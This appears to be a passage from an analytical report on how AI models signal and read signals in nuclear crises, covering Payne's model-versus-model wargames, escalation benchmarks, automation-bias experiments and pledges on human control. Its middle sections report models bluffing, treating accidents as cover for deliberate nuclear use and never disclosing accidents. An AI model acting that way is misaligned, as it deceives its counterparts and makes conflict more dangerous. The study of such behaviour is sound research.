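For turn 19, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would choose an all-out conventional effort, which would have scored 100, citing GPT-5.2's earlier failures to act on its threats and Gemini's own nuclear superiority. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule then raised this by three steps to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres, and the game ended.

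On the decisive turn, GPT-5.2 chose exactly what it had announced, and the accident produced the whole 275-point gap. Two of Payne's footnotes give its choice as 1,000, which contradicts his main text. Payne presents the episode as a model exploiting its reputation for not following through, but the passages he quotes contain no plan to use 18 turns of restraint as a disguise. In them, GPT-5.2 predicted that Gemini would expand its own nuclear attack and aimed to improve its position before turn 20. Gemini's forecast was badly wrong even without the accident, but that does not mean GPT-5.2 had set out to deceive it.

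### When a record of restraint misleads

Governments generally want their words and actions to match so that others will believe them. But opponents came to believe that GPT-5.2 would hold back. In games without a deadline, they learned that they could escalate without much risk of a strong response. In games with a deadline, they expected the restraint to continue and were caught off guard when it stopped.

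Claude misread GPT-5.2 on turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff. Claude was close to the five-point lead in territory that would have won the game outright, and it took GPT-5.2's earlier failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve might be weakening. Claude predicted a demonstration explosion, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities and won the game.

The earlier turns were weak evidence about the last ones because the situation had changed. Until the final turn, a player that holds back can still act later. If an analyst has seen a rival hold back 18 times out of 18, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, gives a 1 in 20 chance that the rival will strike next time. That estimate is reasonable if the next occasion resembles the others, but it could be far too low if the rival now faces certain defeat.

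Opponents partly adjusted. They rated GPT-5.2's resolve "highly credible" 67 per cent of the time in deadline games, compared with 43 per cent in games without a deadline. In a different game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but it still predicted only another threat.

Like human leaders, models can abandon restraint when they run out of time, so a rival studying a model's record should ask whether the model was losing, whether it had a deadline and what its instructions said. Outside observers may be able to establish the first two but are unlikely to see the instructions.

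### When credible threats speed up a conflict

When Claude played a copy of itself in Payne's simulation, each side found the other highly credible, yet they reached the nuclear part of the scale on turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7. One copy was close to defeat on turn 5. Two turns later it threatened to destroy cities while its opponent made a lesser nuclear threat, and it won. This seemed to be the reverse of what deterrence theory generally expects, which is that both sides will be more careful if they believe each other's threats.

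He calls this a credibility trap. Each side predicted that the other would keep escalating and concluded that it had to escalate further itself. One copy wrote that if it backed down, rivals everywhere would learn that pressure worked. Schelling's advice to attach an assurance to every threat was also hard to follow, because the scenario included a warning to the leading power that backing down would bring challenges from around the world.

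The evidence for a general trap is thin. GPT-5.2 also found its own copy highly credible, but their game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The two copies of Gemini found each other much less credible and reached the nuclear part of the scale on turn 1. Each pairing played only one game, and Claude's and GPT-5.2's games against themselves used different scenarios. Together, the games suggest that the effect of credibility depends on what the other side is expected to do. A player has more reason to hurry if it is sure that its opponent will attack than if it is sure that its opponent will wait.

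In the other games, opponents reduced their level of escalation on the next turn after only 77 of 285 conditional threats (27 per cent). GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34, and opponents de-escalated at similar rates after each model's threats. After a model used nuclear weapons, opponents de-escalated in 4 of 28 cases. There is no figure for how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened or attacked them, so it is impossible to tell whether the threats made de-escalation more likely, less likely or neither.

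### How opponents read accidents

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider telling their opponent about them, but no model did. Some instead looked for an advantage in the accidents. Claude wrote that an accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear deployment, and Gemini planned to benefit from appearing more willing to take risks than it was.

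Opponents might have doubted an honest confession, as with the foreign minister's call after the patrol boat collision, but silence left them with only their own explanations.

Opposing models generally assumed that accidents were deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude had a "consistent escalation bias" and that its signals were unreliable. After another, Gemini wrote that Claude had gone beyond its stated intentions in four of the last five turns and was willing to break international norms. Payne compares this assumption with the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. The assumption also fits Jervis's hypothesis about centralisation.

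The models' reading was sometimes reasonable, though. Even at the highest accident rate of 15 per cent, the chance of at least four accidents in five turns is only about 0.2 per cent, so Gemini was right to think that Claude had meant most of those escalations. Across all the games, if accidents caused at most 46 of about 105 overshoots, an opponent that assumed intent would have been right more often than not, but wrong to treat the chance of an accident as zero.

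### Where the escalation comes from

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Strategic nuclear war happened three times, twice because of an accident and once because Gemini chose it.

The rules encouraged much of this. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference, so a player could not gain ground by escalating less than its opponent. The scenarios also warned repeatedly about the consequences of looking weak. In response to a related concern that Cold War cues steered the models, Payne points out that they behaved very differently under the same instructions. This is good evidence that behavior depends on the model, but it does not establish how often the models would use nuclear weapons if the rules did not reward escalation.

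*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game with a very different result. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players lead two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

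They suggest that escalation may come more from a game's goals than from the models. But they ran each version only a few times, and they do not know whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains why their results differ from Payne's. They propose varying these two features separately in a few hundred games with a single model.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look to the texts used to train models. The classic books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length but contain much less about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would learn mainly from the exaggerated version.

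These explanations are compatible. A model may have learned many arguments for escalation and use them mainly when it is instructed to win. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models on a dispute over Greenland and found that all eight escalated more when the scenario's wording emphasised coercion. The rate of escalatory choices rose from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent. Mistral Large 3 told few detectable lies in one of the most escalatory games, so a model can be both honest and aggressive.

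### Other tests and newer models

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for advice on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 to 23 per cent. Gemini recommended using them more often than any other model, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent.

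That result is measured per decision, while nuclear use in 20 of 21 games is measured per game, and each game gives the players many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision independently had a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it, and a 9 per cent chance would raise that to about 95 per cent. Decisions in a real game are not independent, since one strike makes another more likely, but the comparison still suggests that part of the difference comes from counting games instead of decisions.

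Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. A rival who obtained a copy of a ministry's model and asked it once for a recommendation might therefore get a different answer from the one the minister received. The answers also varied with the state being advised, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

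Language can also affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave models a history of nine rounds of escalation and asked for the final move. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese than in English.

None of these experiments compared announcements with actions. *When Agents Lie* (2026) did so in six simple games with no military content, and found that each of three models broke its commitments almost never or almost always, or somewhere in between, depending on the game. It also distinguished breaches that the model had planned before its announcement from later changes of course. In one game, where somebody has to make a sacrifice for the whole group to benefit, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5 per cent of its breaches. Payne's match rates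 don't separate planned lies from changes of mind, although a rival would learn different things about the sender's intentions from each.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that models also readily broke public promises when doing so was to their advantage. But the researchers had written the promises and assigned them to the models. The paper argues that a model would probably break its own promises too. This is plausible, but a promise that someone else made for the model is a weaker test of its honesty.

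### From players to advisers

These results can matter even if no language model controls nuclear weapons, because a model could influence a crisis by recommending moves or drafting messages. But an adviser's job differs from that of a player in a simulation. Payne told the models to give a public signal and a private action on every turn and allowed the two to differ, which may have suggested to them that bluffing was part of the game. In a ministry, one official might ask a model to draft a statement while another asks a different model about ship movements. Any gap between the statement and the movements could then come from poor coordination rather than deception.

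Because no humans played the game, it is hard to say whether the models were unusually deceptive or aggressive. People playing under the same rules might also have bluffed, misread accidents and used nuclear weapons on the last turn. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data about models but reveal little about how a war between human-led states would unfold. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes a related criticism of abstract scenarios and describes research using a more concrete one, a crisis over Taiwan in 2030.

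The personalities Payne describes are also unlikely to last, since newer versions would soon replace the models, as he wrote himself. A foreign ministry would be unwise to use his results to predict what a current version of Claude or GPT will do. His finding that a model can seem restrained in one setting and aggressive in another is more useful, because *When Agents Lie* and the Greenland experiment found similar shifts with other models and games.

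A more direct test of signalling would have people interpret a model's signals. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced a Russian team run by ChatGPT. Over five turns, they had to decide whether a Russian drilling platform anchored near Norway's Svalbard archipelago, with a naval escort, was a commercial venture or a military encroachment. A game like this could test whether officials misread a model more often than they misread a person, if it were repeated enough times and a second group faced a human Russian team.

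## What happens when AI reads the other side's signals

A government can also use AI to interpret what its rival does. Software then processes the signal before it reaches the leader who has to respond.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an American army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken a team of 2,000 in 2003. But finding a missile launcher is different from working out what a rival means by moving it. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020) distinguishes prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgement, which decides how much each possible outcome matters. It argues that machine learning makes prediction easier and human judgement more valuable.

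### From a ship's movement to a leader's decision

Suppose the state that sent the destroyers to the strait now wants to calm things down. It pulls the ships back 20 miles, spreads them out and switches off their targeting radars, and it expects the other government to recognise this as restraint.

The other government's satellites and radio receivers detect that the destroyers have moved and that their radar signals have stopped. A classifier, which is software that sorts data into categories, compares this pattern with training examples from naval exercises, in which ships often spread out and went silent before a simulated attack. It gives "attack preparation" a score of 0.55, "routine manoeuvre" 0.25 and "unknown" 0.20. A language model then writes a one-line summary saying that the destroyers have dispersed and gone silent, consistent with preparations for an attack. The prime minister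 reads it and puts the air force on alert.

No component broke down, but the prime minister never learned that the move might be a gesture of restraint. One cause was the training data. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) points out that developers would have to train a nuclear warning system on simulated data, because there is no large set of real nuclear attacks. Simulations reflect their designers' beliefs about how an enemy would behave. Brookings notes more broadly that military problems tend to be ambiguous and reliable data tends to be sparse. A rival might also hack the system or feed it false signals.

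The classifier also had no category for restraint, much like Jervis's observer who lacks a concept for what he is seeing. Developers of a warning system concentrate on threats. Restraint may also leave no new radar track to classify, as when a state quietly cancels an exercise. A category for restraint would need examples, and it is often unclear, even years later, whether a withdrawal was a concession or a preparation for something else.

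The summary then left out the scores. The classifier had given 0.45 to explanations other than an attack, but the prime minister saw only the leading explanation. Even the full set of scores would not have given her the probability of an attack, because they measured how well the movement fitted the available categories. A system can identify a ship as a destroyer with 98 per cent confidence without providing any evidence about why it is there. Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a study of trust in military AI, favours systems that show uncertainty. The summary could have listed a withdrawal as another possibility and named evidence that would help distinguish it from an attack, such as whether the ships were taking on ammunition.

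The prime minister may have thought she was only being careful. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, argues that governments often need less confidence to respond to an event than to interpret it. But a precaution can become part of the crisis. The rival has just pulled its ships back and now sees the air force going on alert. The commentary suggests asking whether a response is visible, whether it can be reversed, and whether it creates commitments or closes off options before leaders understand what has happened. By those tests, the prime minister would have done better to start by privately requesting more intelligence.

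If she asks a language model what to do next, the advice may depend on which model she uses and which country she governs. For the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), CSIS and the AI company Scale tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models made significantly more escalatory recommendations than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The advice also varied with the country, as it did in Jensen and colleagues' later benchmark. The models often recommended less escalatory and interventionist actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

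Newer models have replaced all seven, so the ranking is of little use now. The test also measured only recommendations, so it cannot show whether a model interpreted the situation differently for each country or interpreted it the same way but recommended different responses.

### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

The best-known case of a machine misreading the other side, the 1983 false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed, predates modern AI. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the new Soviet satellite system Oko reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Relations were already tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing all 269 people aboard.

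Petrov reported a malfunction. He later explained that he had expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered on the satellites as the flames of rocket engines.

His argument about the number of missiles concerned American intentions. A surprise attack with five missiles would have left the Soviet Union able to retaliate with almost its whole arsenal, so starting a war that way would have made little sense. A classifier trained only to recognise rocket flames could not have taken this into account, however accurate it was.

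Horowitz warns that even if a country kept officers like Petrov, they might defer to an AI warning system. He thinks nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the alarm, though that is hard to know because Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. RSIS cites the case alongside one from 1995, when Russian leaders had to judge whether a scientific rocket launched from Norway was a threat. In both cases, people had time to reconsider the warning.

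Petrov's distrust was the right response to a false alarm. If the five missiles had been real, it would have used up some of the few minutes Soviet leaders had to respond. His example therefore supports giving officers independent evidence, such as ground radar readings, and enough time to use it. It is a poor argument for ignoring machines in general.

### How people use AI advice

Petrov's case is a single example, but experiments can measure automation bias in larger groups. They can also measure the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

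In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

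Participants' willingness to switch after AI advice depended on their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI are the most likely to trust it too much.

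Some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in the practice rounds. As their background in AI increased, the share of their switches that corrected an error rose from around 50 to nearly 70 per cent. The estimate for the most experienced people is less certain, because three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

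Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Their main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture:

| Rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
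|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow bad advice. Over the whole experiment, they switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. That is roughly how a careful user should behave. Military training may be the reason, but the experiment did not test this, and the public had taken part three years earlier.

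The figures for rejecting correct advice probably exaggerate people's distrust. Each of the 702 civilians completed five easier rounds, and about four in nine of those rounds should have included AI advice, for a total of about 1,560. The comparison covers 1,592 rounds, which is close to that total, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch would count as having rejected good advice.

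*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, provides stronger evidence of distrust. It describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike might cause high collateral damage. Explanations of the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

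Reducing aversion to AI recommendations helps only if the recommendations deserve more trust. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely. People in an experiment may also check recommendations more carefully than tired officers with a long list of targets to review.

Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) studied crisis decisions more directly, in two large simulations with military and policy professionals. According to a summary by VCU's Wilder School, some participants had no AI, some had it as a decision-support tool, and some faced a crisis in which AI had authority to make decisions. When AI was in charge in several respects, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people traditionally do in a crisis.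 The summary calls the AI "part of the toolbox", so it was apparently on the participants' own side. If so, the hesitation is evidence about how people work with their own AI, not how they interpret a rival's.

None of these experiments involved using AI to work out a rival's intentions. The pictures in the aircraft test had a correct answer that participants could check. A prime minister looking at the destroyers may have no such check, and may not find out whether the advice was right even after the crisis.

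### When two automated systems respond to each other

Suppose both states also let software take some defensive steps without human approval. One navy's system detects an unfamiliar radar and jams it. The other navy's system classifies jamming as a sign of attack and turns on its missile-defence radars. The first system detects those radars and moves armed drones within range of them. If each step takes 10 seconds and officials need 10 minutes to arrange a call, the systems could take 60 steps before the two governments spoke.

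Whether the exchange escalates or dies down depends on how strongly each system responds. If every response is 20 per cent stronger than the move before it, the tenth will be about six times as strong as the original move, but if every response is 20 per cent weaker, the tenth will be about a tenth as strong. The exchange can escalate without either system malfunctioning. A navy that tested its own system thoroughly might still miss the danger, because the outcome also depends on rules in the rival's software that the navy cannot see.

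Something similar happened in American financial markets during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment firm used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by the volume of recent trading, without regard to price. High volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but much of that afternoon's volume came from high-frequency trading programs rapidly trading the same contracts among themselves. As volume rose, the selling program sped up.

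In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The Dow Jones index of leading American shares was at one point down almost 1,000 points on the day. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall, and prices soon recovered most of their losses.

The comparison with a military crisis is limited. The traders' exchanges could halt trading for everyone and later cancel some trades. Two hostile navies have no shared operator to impose a pause, and a sinking can't be undone. On the other hand, warships take hours to move, and governments can require a person to approve each step. The danger is therefore greater in cyber operations, jamming and missile defence, where useful responses may have to come within seconds. The closest military illustration is RAND's wargame, in which the speed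 of autonomous systems contributed to escalation.

Speed can also affect decisions that people still make. Horowitz notes that governments afraid of losing a conventional war very quickly may adopt riskier nuclear plans, such as launching their missiles on warning of an attack or giving commanders launch authority in advance. Leaders under time pressure are more likely to rely on intuition than on careful reasoning.

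### Why AI might improve interpretation

People misread rivals even when software does not mislead them. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. On that account, more trust in the system would have prevented the deaths.

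Software could also help with some of the errors that Jervis described. An analyst who fears an attack may remember the one time a rival's exercise turned into an invasion. A program could retrieve every comparable exercise and calculate how many ended peacefully. It could also record small pieces of contrary evidence that a person would explain away one at a time. This would not settle what the rival wanted, but it could give the analyst a better starting point.

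Some evidence suggests that AI can do related work well. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the best of several AI tools produced tactical plans faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. The experiment used a complex scenario that Air Force training does not usually cover. Tactical planning is still easier to assess than reading a rival's intentions, because planners can check, for example, whether a plan sends an aircraft farther than its fuel allows.

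Faster analysis might also give leaders more time to think. Suppose a missile would take 30 minutes to arrive and officers need 12 minutes to detect and confirm it, leaving the leader 18 minutes to decide. If software cuts detection and confirmation to 4 minutes, the leader has 26. Horowitz argues that this could reduce the pressure to respond hastily to a false warning. But militaries may use the saved time to act sooner. CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, praising AI in March 2026 for turning "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds".

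Officials who distrust a system may lose the time it saves them if they check everything it produces. The participants in Whyte's simulations who asked for more intelligence would have been slower to act, and Brookings warns that automating parts of a decision can make it harder for an organisation to reach one. Delay is useful if it prevents retaliation against an accident, but harmful if a rival has offered to pull back and will withdraw the offer if nobody answers.

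Horowitz also doubts that governments will be as careless as many who warn about AI assume. Militaries want their weapons to work, test them extensively and like to keep control of them, especially nuclear weapons.

### Trust, performance and second-strike forces

Horowitz thinks both sides of this argument may be right at different times, depending on whether people's trust in a system matches its performance. He describes three stages. When a technology is new, excitement may lead people to trust it more than they should. After accidents and disappointments, they may trust it too little even as it improves. With enough experience, they learn what it can and cannot do and trust it accordingly.

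Officials who misjudge the accuracy of a warning system can badly misjudge the chance of an attack. Suppose they put that chance at 10 per cent before they receive a warning. If the system is right 80 per cent of the time, both when an attack is coming and when it is not, the warning should raise their estimate to 31 per cent. If they wrongly believe that the system is right 99 per cent of the time, they will raise it to 92 per cent. They will make an equally large error in the other direction if the system is right 99 per cent of the time but they think it is right only 80 per cent of the time, because they will estimate 31 per cent instead of 92.

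Horowitz considers the early period of excessive trust the most dangerous for nuclear stability. Too little trust is also risky because officials might ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. But he allows that a little extra doubt may be useful in detecting missile attacks, as a hedge against automation bias.

Users of a crisis-warning system may never reach the calibrated stage. People learn how far to trust a weather forecast because they find out the next day whether it rained. Real attacks are so rare that officers would see many false alarms but almost no correct warnings. Frequent updates would make learning harder still, because users might have to start again with each new model.

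Horowitz also argues that a government's willingness to automate depends partly on its confidence in its second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons it could still use after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government that trusts these forces can wait to find out whether a warning is real, so it has little reason to accept a risky AI system to save a few minutes. One that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has much more reason to automate. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted to do so than the United States. Autocratic leaders may also want to automate because they often distrust their own officers and might prefer a machine that would not disobey.

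AI could also weaken the confidence that makes restraint possible. Drones and software that combines data from many sensors might help a rival track mobile missile launchers on land, and networks of underwater sensors might help it follow submarines. Horowitz is sceptical that this will soon make a disarming strike practical. The launchers could move after a drone found them and before a missile arrived, and tracking submarines would require a very large number of sensors and better batteries as well as better AI. But a government that believes a rival can find its launchers, even wrongly, may automate its warnings or prepare to fire sooner.

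Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. His argument does imply that the countries least sure of their ability to retaliate will take the greatest risks with AI. Researchers could eventually check this prediction, but secrecy will make that difficult, since those countries also have the most reason to hide how their warning systems work.

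## Declarations, notifications and crisis channels for military AI

Governments that keep their warning systems secret can still tell a rival something about how those systems work. A confidence-building measure is an agreed or unilateral step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding between rivals, such as giving notice of a missile test. In a crisis, declarations help an outside observer learn who decides on the other side, advance notifications help show what is about to happen, and hotlines and incident reports help establish what has just happened.

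### Promises about who decides

France, Britain and the United States made the broadest promise about nuclear decisions in a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" what they called "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The most important word is "informing", which extends the promise from the order to use nuclear weapons to the work that leads up to it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who used to run Project Maven, quotes this sentence and points out that the working paper doesn't mention AI.

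President Biden and President Xi made a narrower agreement in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording would allow a government to use AI throughout its nuclear command system, as long as a person made the final decision. Later descriptions often make the agreement sound broader. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), for instance, describes an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

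President Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That would cover conventional forces as well as nuclear ones, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes an account by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi spoke more generally of ensuring that "AI remains under human control".

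A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, notes that Washington has not explained how much human involvement would be enough. A commander might have to confirm every strike or only approve the operation as a whole. It is also unclear what counts as "major". An uncrewed patrol boat ramming a coastguard vessel would probably not qualify, although it could start a crisis.

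Larger groups of countries have endorsed more general texts. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. Endorsing governments agree, among other things, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to train users to guard against automation bias, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Horowitz counts sixty endorsing countries, not including China or Russia. The original draft included the nuclear sentence from the 2022 working paper, but Shanahan notes that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

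That sentence reappeared, almost word for word, in the "Blueprint for Action" from the September 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul. About sixty countries endorsed the blueprint, but China did not, and the hosts had not invited Russia. At the next REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

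Votes at the United Nations have drawn wider support. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia both opposed it. The United States had already promised not to let machines control nuclear weapons, so a vote against the resolution doesn't show that a government wants them to. China has also supported a UN role in governing military AI, most recently in a joint statement with the Netherlands, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

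### What human control of nuclear use leaves out

According to Shanahan, American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. Force management means assigning, training and maintaining nuclear forces, and planning means preparing plans for their use. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and events. The fourth function is decision-making, and the fifth is force direction, in which the military carries out the decision. The Biden-Xi sentence clearly applies to decision-making. It does not mention situation monitoring, which produces the warning that reaches a president, or planning, which produces the options he chooses from.

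A president who trusted an unreliable warning system too much could order a launch because of a false alarm without breaking the Biden-Xi pledge, since a human would still have controlled the decision.

The 2022 wording covers more but is open to interpretation. A government could say a person was involved in "informing" the decision because an analyst had read a machine-written summary before passing it on. Each government can also decide for itself which actions count as "critical".

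AI could influence nuclear decisions even if governments kept it out of their nuclear systems. In 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he considered its use in neighbouring systems almost certain. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed or could feed into them. A language model might summarise reports about a rival's submarines for a conventional planning team, and the summary might later reach people who advise on nuclear options and do not know that a model wrote it.

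Shanahan therefore wants national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. This would help a president question the advice, but it would help a rival, who sees only the public promise, only if the government also published the rule.

He adds that the mere perception that a state is giving AI a larger nuclear role could be destabilising. A declaration might reduce that fear even if it left gaps, provided the rival did not read too much into it. But a rival who hears "human control" might assume that people have also checked the warning.

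### Russia

Russia has not matched these pledges. Horowitz's list of states that have said they will not integrate AI into key nuclear decisions includes China, France, Britain and the United States, but not Russia. Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the legal authority to use nuclear weapons for the president, but leaves open what software may do before or after he decides. In UN debates, Russian diplomats have accepted in principle that people should control weapons, but they argue that existing international law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of control.

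The first summit between Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin, also held in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, was an opportunity to go further. The three leaders repeated that nobody could win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no time frame, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, summarises the text as UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of officials and the old formula about nuclear war, none of which concerns AI.

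Other governments have more reason to want a clear statement from Russia than from most states, because Russia inherited Perimeter, whose current status is uncertain. Russia's silence is not evidence that it has automated its nuclear decisions.

### Notice before a launch

A notification covers a particular event, unlike a declaration, which applies for years. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice before they launch an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. They state the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area. The notices travel between two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, both staffed day and night.

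The receiving government passes the notice to its warning officers, who then know to expect a launch. An attacker could send a false notice, but the officers can compare the missile's path with the announced landing area and will know within minutes if it is heading somewhere else. Such a notice is therefore useful even between governments that don't trust each other.

A notification has to reach the right people. On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. They saw an object rising from the Norwegian Sea region that resembled a missile launched from an American submarine.

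Petrov had dismissed his alarm in 1983 partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. That reasoning was less reassuring in 1995, because a single warhead exploding high above Russia might have blinded its radars before a larger attack. The warning went up the chain of command, and officers activated the briefcase President Yeltsin could use to authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it fell into the sea near Svalbard. Specialists still disagree about how close Russia came to responding, and some think Yeltsin exaggerated the episode when he described it the next day.

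Norway had given accurate notice in good time, and the failure was inside the Russian government. In 2000 Russia and the United States agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow to share data on missile launches, but it never opened.

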